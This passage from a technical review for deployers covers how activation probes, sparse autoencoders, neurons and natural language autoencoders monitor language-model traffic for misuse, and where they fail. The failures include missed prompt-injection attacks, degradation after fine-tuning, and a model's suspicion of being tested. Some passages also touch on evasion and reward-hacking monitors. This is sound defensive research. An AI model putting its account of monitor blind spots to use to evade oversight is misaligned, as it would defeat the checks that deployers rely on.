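The Enron emails are all harmless, so every flag on them is a false positive, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples, so small differences mean little. The probe flagged only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of general questions and instructions, even though it had not been trained on that dataset. A deployer with a new kind of traffic could therefore get almost no false alarms or too many to handle.

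Part of the explanation may be that the probes learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so any clue to a prompt's source also gives away its label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source from its activation 89% of the time. If every email in the training data is harmless, for example, a probe can score well by treating anything that looks like an email as harmless. Without Enron, most of the emails left in the training data came from datasets of attacks hidden in emails, so the probes probably learned to treat emails as malicious.

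But these shortcuts don't fully account for the gap. Fomin built a second version of the probe on features that are easier to inspect, and identified 14 features that worked only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed AUROC by 0.1 points, because other features made up for them, so he doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points. One remedy, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, raised recall by 21 points on one set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34 points on attacks hidden in tool output. Some of those directions apparently carry information about both the dataset and the harm.

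An average over held-out datasets is also a poor predictor of how well a probe will work for any one deployer. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. The same probe caught 99% of the attacks hidden in tool output, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

Text monitors also missed attacks in the same data. At similar false-positive rates, the probe caught 53% of the attacks hidden in documents and emails, and LlamaGuard, Meta's text classifier, caught 27%. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect, catching 97% of them to the probe's 65%. Fomin's employer sells security for AI systems, but his code and data are public. A deployer could repeat the whole test, since each training run takes minutes once the activations are saved.

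### Comparing a probe with a text classifier

A simple check for shortcuts is to train a second classifier on the prompt text alone. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may just be detecting vocabulary, and the deployer could get the same result without reading activations.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made this comparison with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" Probes for four models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.73 for the text classifier. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts from other authors, the text classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84, with the probe for Llama-3.1-8B only 0.03 ahead of the classifier. Tsatsos also cites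 a study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word-count classifiers matched probes, and both failed on new data.

The threshold was a bigger problem than the AUROC. Tsatsos's probes, at their default setting, flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

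In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) show how much it helps to set a probe's threshold on harmless prompts that resemble the deployer's traffic. A threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset flagged 27% of XSTest's safe prompts. When they set the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts instead, it flagged about 5% of the other half and still caught 86% of the unsafe prompts. Resetting the threshold this way controls the false-positive rate, but it can't restore recall on attacks that the probe doesn't recognise.

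Tsatsos is an independent researcher, and Alpman and Altun work at a small company and a university in Istanbul. Both studies used downloadable models and their code is public, so a deployer could repeat them.

### Typing errors

A probe can also miss familiar requests if the user types carelessly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) built a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B using 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. It reads only the last token of the user's message. They then added typos to the test messages, averaging 3.3 wrong characters each, such as a neighbouring key pressed in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a deployer tracking only AUROC could easily have overlooked the drop in recall.

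Llama handles typos well. When a user asks for the capital of "Crance", it still answers Paris. But a typo rotates the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, more than the roughly 35 degrees between the last tokens of two unrelated prompts. The effect falls below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens, so typos near the end of a message do the most damage to a probe that reads the last token.

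The best remedy for this probe was to read the activation at a later token. The engine adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that text. The engine then discards the added text and generates the answer from the original message. David and colleagues retrained the probe for the new position, and it caught 98.7% of malicious prompts with typing errors. Training the original probe on messages with errors raised its detection rate to only 93.8%.

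Probes that read every token lost at most half a point, so they hardly needed a remedy. But when errors ran through the whole message, the loss depended on how these probes combined tokens. With a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged evenly over the message lost 17 points of recall, while probes that concentrated on the most relevant tokens lost about 4.

David and colleagues describe the errors they added as a stress test and don't claim that users make this exact combination. Their results on held-out datasets are more worrying. On the seven datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, the single-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, even without added typos. Reading at a later position raised this to 47.2%. All three researchers work at Zenity, but the data and code are public here as well.

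### Long inputs

Google DeepMind's researchers found an even larger failure when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. Their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, covers requests for help with cyberattacks. They made the long test inputs by combining short prompts with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

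Averaging fails here because the harmful part is a small fraction of the input. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 8 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −2, the average is −1.999, compared with −2 without the request. Using the highest token score instead solves this, but a harmless input of the same length then has 900,000 chances to set off a false alarm.

The researchers selected a design that takes a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd token, and a window is small enough for a short harmful passage to fill.

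| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | Highest token score from each of several scoring rules, added up | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | Learned weighted average | 1.3% | 1.2% |

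The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can handle long inputs if it trains on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Most deployers would do better to change how the probe combines tokens, which takes a few lines of code.

Even with a better design, the selected probe missed 9% of short attacks and 26% of harmful conversations with several turns, although its training data included such conversations. No probe or language model was best on every kind of test data. The researchers conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a suitable design. A deployer should therefore collect examples of each kind of session it expects, including long documents, extended conversations and harmless requests that resemble attacks.

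A cascade made up for some of the remaining weaknesses. The probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of queries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They also cost about one-fiftieth as much as sending every query to Flash. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. Outsiders can't repeat these tests, because Gemini's weights and Google's traffic data are private, but they can use the designs.

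People who try to evade a monitor lower its detection rate further, and neither Google's probes nor its language models came close to solving this.

### Fine-tuning and quantisation

The model can change as well as the traffic. In the worked example near the start, a probe with *w* = (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* = −1 gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.82, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If fine-tuning shifts the activation for the same request to (2, −1, 0), the score falls to 0.62 and the request no longer triggers an alert. The model's activations may still distinguish this request from harmless ones, but no longer along *w*.

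*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether linear probes still work after a model is changed. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in up to 12 ways and tested the same probes again without retraining them. Repeating this with different layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

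Some of the changes were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others were forms of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only small additions to the weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
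| Quantisation, three families of methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8 to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning often harmed the probes' performance, while quantisation did almost no harm. Across all the changes, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data, which may have altered the activations that the personal-data probes read. The percentages describe Duan's set of probes, many of which differ only in their layer or training sample, so they don't give the odds for any particular deployer.

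AUROC again understated the drop in performance. For harmful requests, the median drop was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. For high-stakes situations, the median drops were 0.014 and nearly 12 percentage points.

The changed model usually still contains the information the probes need. When Duan retrained a sample of the failed probes on it, they typically recovered 98% of what they had lost. An easier repair needs no labels. The deployer runs the same ordinary texts through the old and new models, fits a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applies it before the old probe. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a case as repaired once it had regained half its loss or passed 0.70. The probes for harmful requests returned to their original level. Any deployer that has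 kept the old weights could do this, but both of Duan's models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

Quantisation can also change what the model does, which is another reason to test at the precision users will get. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that storing a model in 8 bits didn't change a preference it had learned in training, while storing it in 4 bits shifted the preference, though the model remained fluent. The study doesn't test probes, so it doesn't show whether a probe would have detected the shift.

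### New versions and different models

A deployer that moves to a new version of a model may be able to keep its probe if both versions come from the same base model. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them, unchanged, to two models derived from each base, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained further. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

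Tsatsos's result seems more encouraging than Duan's, but the choice of task may explain much of the difference. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, and Duan's probes that held up best were trained on it too. The old threshold was also less reliable than the AUROC figures suggest. Tsatsos's probes flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the reasoning models, up from 29 to 42% on the base models.

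*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) confirmed that an unchanged probe does not work on an unrelated model. Probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length, did no better than guessing. Bakker and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm, propose instead describing each activation by its angles to the same model's activations on a fixed set of example texts, 600 in their safety tests. Any model can process those texts, so the descriptions are comparable between models.

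Probes built on these descriptions transferred only partially. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges, AUROC averaged 0.86 after transfer and 0.95 without it. On model families not used to develop the probes, AUROC ranged from 0.79 for OLMo-3-7B to 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B, but these figures are uncertain because the newer models gave few unsafe answers.

Alpman and Altun had more success by rotating the probe. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. On XSTest, the rotated probes reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained directly on the new model. The method worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to please the user, where AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Two models often behave differently on the same prompt, so labels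 based on one model's behaviour may be wrong for another.

Even so, Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model whenever the labelled texts still exist, because this takes little compute and usually works better. Rotation is for deployers that have lost their training data or never had it, for example because a vendor supplied the probe.

Most of the tests in these four studies use models with fewer than 33 billion parameters, and none of the studies tracks a probe across successive releases of a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi. A deployer of such a model has no published figure to rely on and must run its own tests.

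### New system prompts

Deployers change their system prompts much more often than their models. A new system prompt can affect a probe even if users ask for the same things, because the activations of later tokens depend on the prompt. None of these studies measures how much a new system prompt changes a probe's accuracy.

The closest evidence comes from Bakker and Louizos, who shortened the instructions around trivia questions. The AUROC of probes transferred from another model changed by about one point, and probes trained on the same model lost somewhat more. This is weak evidence about how a misuse probe would perform in a real product, because these probes predicted which answer was right, and changing a few words of formatting is a much smaller change than adding pages of instructions and tool descriptions.

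### A test routine for deployers

A deployer can find most of these problems with data it already has. It can group its labelled conversations by source, such as a public dataset, a red-teaming vendor or one of its own products. It can then train the probe on all the groups except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each group. The worst result is a better guide than the average to how badly the probe could do on a new customer's traffic. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same splits shows whether the activations add anything beyond the text.

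The next step is to measure the false-positive rate on the deployer's own logs. If misuse is rare, nearly every session in a random sample is harmless, so the share the probe flags is close to its false-positive rate. A reviewer needs to read only the flagged sessions to remove real misuse from the count. The threshold is best set on one month's logs and checked on the next month's, because a random split of a single month would hide any change in the traffic. If the threshold flags 50 of 5,000 sessions in the first month, around 50 of the same number in the second would be reassuring, and 80 would suggest the traffic has changed.

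The deployer should also calculate separate rates for different kinds of traffic, as Google did. If security staff account for 2.5% of a company's sessions, and the probe flags 20% of their sessions and 0.5% of everyone else's, the overall rate is only about 1%. The deployer should also calculate separate rates for the longest sessions and for each language.

Finally, the deployer should keep a fixed test set of harmful and harmless conversations and rerun it after every change. It should compare recall at the false-positive rate it uses in practice, not AUROC.

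| Change | What to do before relying on the probe again |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Run the fixed test set at the new precision |
| Fine-tuning | Run the fixed test set, and expect to realign or retrain the probe |
| New version of the same model | Test the old probe, retrain it if recall has fallen, and reset the threshold |
| Different model | Train a new probe on the saved conversations |
| New system prompt or tools | Run the fixed test set with the new prompt, and reset the threshold on fresh logs |
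| New product or group of customers | Measure false positives on a sample of the new traffic, and label some of it for training |

If the probe judges the model's answers as well as the user's requests, the test set also needs answers from the new model.

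## Do sparse autoencoders add anything to simple probes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually adds little when a deployer can already define and label the harm it wants to detect. In the broadest comparison so far, ordinary probes matched or outperformed probes built on an SAE. The main exception is Rakuten's detector for personal data, which is also the best-documented commercial use. There, the SAE version was better at handling the change from synthetic training data to real messages. An SAE can also help an engineer see what a probe responds to, or search logs for something nobody has labelled, but there are now newer tools for both tasks.

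### How an SAE works

A probe measures one property that its builder chose. An SAE rewrites the whole activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and it learns to do this without labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation *h* into a list of features *f*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*h*′ = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

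ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. *W*ₑ has one row for each feature, which determines when the feature is active. *W*_d has one column for each feature, which is the direction the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. *b*ₑ and *b*_d shift the totals. Training runs ordinary text through the language model, collects the activations and adjusts all four to reduce this loss:

loss = ‖*h* − *h*′‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

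The first term is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the rows of *W*ₑ be the same three directions, let every entry of *b*ₑ be −0.5, and let *b*_d be (0.4, 0.1). For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder computes 1.5, −0.2 and −1.94, and ReLU turns these into (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1.9, 0.1). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.75, so the loss is 0.80. Switching on the second feature at 0.2 would reduce the error to 0.01 but raise the penalty to 0.85, for a loss of 0.86. The penalty therefore favours the description with one active feature. (Training also has to keep the decoder's directions at a fixed length. Otherwise the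 SAE could escape the penalty by making every feature tiny and every direction long.)

Many newer SAEs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest features and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any feature that falls below a learned cut-off.

Training doesn't name the features. Usually a researcher collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. The answers can be rough. Neuronpedia, an online library of interpretability data, gives two automatic descriptions for one feature of Llama-3.1-8B. One is just the word "single". The other, generated by a different model, describes the feature as detecting terms for the design of medical trials, such as "single-arm" and "blinded". An engineer who read only the first description wouldn't know that the feature was related to medicine.

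### What a deployer might gain

An ordinary probe has thousands of weights with no readable meaning, so a reviewer can't tell why it flagged a session. A probe on SAE features has the same formula with *f* in place of *h*:

score = sigmoid(*w* · *f* + *b*)

Each of the probe's weights now belongs to a feature with a description. If the largest weight belongs to a feature for commands that delete files, the alert makes sense. If it belongs to a feature for formal email greetings, the probe has probably learned a shortcut. However, Fomin found that removing such features from his probes barely changed their accuracy.

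Features could also allow detection without labelled examples of harm. A deployer would find a feature described as password theft, use it to score logs, and set a threshold using harmless traffic. The deployer could also look for problems it hadn't thought of by checking which features were much more active this month than last. An ordinary probe can't do this, because it measures only the property in its training labels.

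The encoder adds computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe takes about 8,000 operations per token. Encoding the same activation into 32,768 features takes about 268 million, which is under 2% of the 16 billion operations the model performs per token. If the SAE uses ReLU or JumpReLU, the deployer can compute only the features the probe uses, and 128 of them take about a million operations. A TopK SAE has to compute all the features to find the largest.

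An SAE probe that uses ReLU is a small neural network like the MLP probes described earlier, except that its first layer was trained on unlabelled text and then frozen. An MLP probe trains that layer for the specific task. The SAE therefore has an advantage only if its general-purpose features suit the task, or if the deployer has too few labels to learn better ones.

### Which models have public SAEs

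Many SAEs for small and medium-sized models are free to download, so few deployers would need to train their own. Neuronpedia lists most of the SAEs below. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two Llama models, and its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* covers DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Who published the SAEs |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | David Chanin |
| Qwen 3.5 | David Chanin |
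| Qwen models in the Qwen Scope collection | Alibaba, which develops Qwen |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | David Chanin (7B) and Bartosz Cywinski (32B) |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family | Andy Arditi |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University |
| DeepSeek R1 | Goodfire (one general, one for mathematics) |

Alibaba's is the only collection here from a model's own developer. Outsiders made the rest, so this work doesn't require special access. DeepSeek R1 is the only very large model on the list, and Goodfire says most independent researchers would find it hard to run. Goodfire therefore also published the passages that activate each feature most strongly, to let people study the features without running the model. None of these SAEs fits Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash or GLM-5.2.

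A deployer of one of those models would have to train its own SAE. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a smaller model, but that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. The 3-billion-token run described earlier collected activations for a first SAE on that model. It took about 480 GPU-hours, not including training the SAE, and the activations from a single layer filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire's engineers estimate that a less optimised method would have taken nearly a week on the same machines.

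For comparison, 500 conversations of the length Reflection used contain about 20 million tokens. They would be enough to train a reasonable probe, and one such machine could process them in under half an hour. An SAE also works on one layer of one model, so a deployer that changes models has to find or train another SAE.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they passed the activations through a public SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe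 on those features.

The researchers tested SAE probes by imitating a practitioner who has several methods and must choose one before seeing the test data. The practitioner starts with five kinds of ordinary probe, including linear probes and MLPs, and picks the one that does best on validation data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the final test score went up. This design avoids trying many SAEs and reporting the best on each task, which could easily make SAEs look good.

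With plenty of balanced data, it went down slightly. The practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and on average would have done better without the option. The researchers had expected this, since good labels leave little for an SAE to contribute, so they made the tasks harder:

| Difficulty | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 | No improvement |
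| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" | No improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half | No improvement over a linear probe |
| Unfamiliar test data | 8 tasks, for example in a changed language | Worse than a linear probe |

The row on few examples is the most discouraging for a deployer, because having few labelled examples is the usual reason to consider an SAE. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The code, models and SAEs are public, so a deployer could rerun the comparison with its own task added.

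SAE features helped explain one of the failures. A probe trained to recognise whether an English sentence mentions a living room was tested on sentences in another language. Of the eight features it relied on, one detected mentions of living rooms and another detected materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised AUROC on the test sentences by 0.024. Doing the same on a second task raised AUROC by 0.052, but a third task needed all eight features. SAEs also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and spurious patterns, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simpler methods.

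In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which reports a result more relevant to deployers. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The SAE probes did worse than linear probes, which the researchers describe as "really good and cheap". Partly because of this, the team moved most of its effort away from basic SAE research for the time being. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

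One likely cause is that an SAE loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss by replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions. The model then typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Newer SAEs may lose less. But a probe that reads only the SAE's features can't use any information the encoder drops, while an ordinary probe still can.

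OpenAI's 2025 study of prompted probing, however, found that SAE-based probes did better than probes on raw activations when there was no compute to spare for extra prompting. The study pooled SAE features over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues' main tests used only the last token. This may explain part of the disagreement, since how a probe combines tokens had a large effect in the comparisons of ordinary probes.

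### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten's detector, mentioned earlier for its training on synthetic text, looks for personal data in messages to the company's AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, describes the system and its tests.

The system reads activations from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the customer and is used only for this purpose. For each token, the system takes the activation at layer 12, encodes it into 32,768 SAE features and passes them to a classifier. The classifier labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these. A deployer could use this design even if its main model were closed. But it would have to run an extra 8-billion-parameter model on every message, so it would lose the usual advantage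 of reusing activations that the main model has already computed.

The team trained several detectors on the same synthetic data and tested them on real messages. The SAE probe and the main ordinary probe both used classifiers made of many decision trees, so neither was linear. The other detectors were attention probes and DeBERTa, a small text model the team fine-tuned for the task.

| Compared with the SAE probe | Result |
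|---|---|
| Probes on raw activations | Found clearly less of the personal data in real messages |
| Attention probes | Held up better than other raw-activation probes, but still found less |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Equal on exact matches, better on partial matches |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to do the task | F1 of 51%, against 96% for the SAE probe |
| GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Similar accuracy, at about 10 and 500 times the cost |

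F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and is high only if both are. An exact match means the detector marked exactly the right tokens. A partial match means it marked at least half of them as personal data of any kind. Goodfire's customer page gives the smaller cost ratio as 15 instead of 10.

This is real evidence in favour of SAEs, since the tests used production messages and Rakuten put the system into service. But DeBERTa, a text classifier that doesn't use activations, did at least as well and is considerably smaller than the model that the SAE probe needs. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings. It argues that once the model behind the probe is running, a deployer can add detectors for other things with little training and almost no extra computation, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would have to be retrained or supplemented with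 another one. The SAE features should also be easier to check, although the post reports no results on this.

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE probes did better, and they suggest several reasons. The gap between synthetic and real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Their SAE had eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, while earlier work mostly used 32 times as many, and very large SAEs tend to split one concept across many narrow features. The detector also labels single tokens instead of whole prompts. Finally, much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B doesn't officially support. In a separate test on synthetic data, the SAE probes did better on Japanese and on mixed text but not on English alone, though the Japanese test used a different SAE and a different version of Llama.

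Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and outsiders can't check the results on Rakuten's messages. But they can copy the design, because Llama-3.1-8B and SAEs for it are public. A deployer with multilingual traffic and only synthetic training data has the most reason to try it.

Goodfire has since relied less on SAEs in its public work. In February 2026, it added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announcing that it had retired its SAE demo and API. In September 2026, it described its monitors for reward hacking simply as probes. Product decisions are weak evidence about accuracy, but these suggest that a company with unusual expertise in SAEs doesn't consider them essential for monitoring.

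### Single neurons as detectors

The model already contains something that resembles an SAE. The feed-forward network in each layer has thousands of hidden units, called neurons, and each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is:

feed-forward update = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + *a*₃*v*₃ + …

An SAE's decoder has the same form, with features in place of the activities *a*. If individual neurons had interpretable meanings, a deployer could use them as detectors without training anything.

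Researchers mostly gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons, and SAEs were meant to separate them. In a widely read Goodfire essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong and that researchers can study neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports part of this argument with evidence that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

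In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open-weight models as monitors for harmful text. For each kind of harmful text, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and the words they make the model more likely to produce. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

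Neurons are therefore a reasonable starting point for a deployer with no labels, but a poor substitute for a probe once the deployer has some. The weights are public, and in November 2026 Neuronpedia published data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its users, so a deployer can do much of the searching without a GPU.

The explanations need checking, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description doesn't mention John at all. By their measure this neuron has one consistent meaning, and they found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. But a readable neuron may still not match the deployer's policy.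 A security team that used this one to detect password cracking would also get alerts for text about the Gospel of John.

Larger models may also need more neurons for the same job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token in one Qwen model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay). inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same small loss of accuracy in each (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Nobody in this debate has measured how this affects detection in a trillion-parameter model.

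Reading neurons on a live server takes some extra engineering, because most of the serving tools compared earlier capture the residual stream or a layer's total output, where the neurons' contributions have already been combined. DMI is the most likely to work, since it captures nearly all internal tensors. Otherwise, a deployer can copy the vector that enters the feed-forward network and use the public weights to recompute the few neurons it needs. In Llama-style models, each neuron takes only two weighted sums and a multiplication.

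### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the monitored model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a new activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two:

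loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(description)‖²

The reconstructor learns from its errors through ordinary training, and the verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both parts on summaries of text written by Claude. After this first stage, the NLA accounts for about 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and full training raises this to 60 to 80%.

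The descriptions are appealing for monitoring because they need no interpretation. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word, although nobody had trained a probe for that. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers.

But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the training objective doesn't require accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but often get details wrong. For example, a description of a passage on Korean royal records may name a source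 that the passage never mentions. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Reviewers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning that way.

NLAs are too slow to replace a probe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per description, checking every token would take roughly 300 times as much computation as processing the conversation.

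A deployer could check a sample of tokens instead. To find out whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade the NLA's descriptions of them. This still requires generating about 15,000 tokens per transcript, and it can miss short passages. In one test scenario, the NLA detected the suspicion less often than a plain reading of the transcripts did, because Claude stated it in just one sentence of a long answer. If the harmful part of an answer makes up 1% of its tokens, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time.

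A text monitor would also be the stronger choice for most questions about content. The researchers tested whether the descriptions revealed known facts about a text, and they note that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all of these tests. The NLA adds something only where the model has computed information that doesn't appear in the text. A deployer can try an NLA on a rented machine if Anthropic has released one for the model it runs. Otherwise, it would first have to train one by running reinforcement learning on two copies of the model.

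### Choosing a tool

| Job | Tool to try first | When to use something else |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a known kind of harm on live traffic | Ordinary probe | If a small fine-tuned text classifier does as well, it is easier to run |
| The same, with synthetic training data or several languages | Ordinary probe and SAE probe, side by side | Keep the SAE only if it wins on real traffic |
| Find the first examples of a harm nobody has labelled | Neurons or SAE features, along with text search | Switch to a probe once there are labels |
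| Check what a probe has learned | SAE features | Test on held-out datasets, which needs no SAE |
| Investigate one puzzling alert | NLA, if one exists for the model | Read the transcript first |
| Look for unexpected behaviour in old logs | SAE features on everything, NLA on a small sample | If the behaviour shows in the text, a text monitor is simpler |

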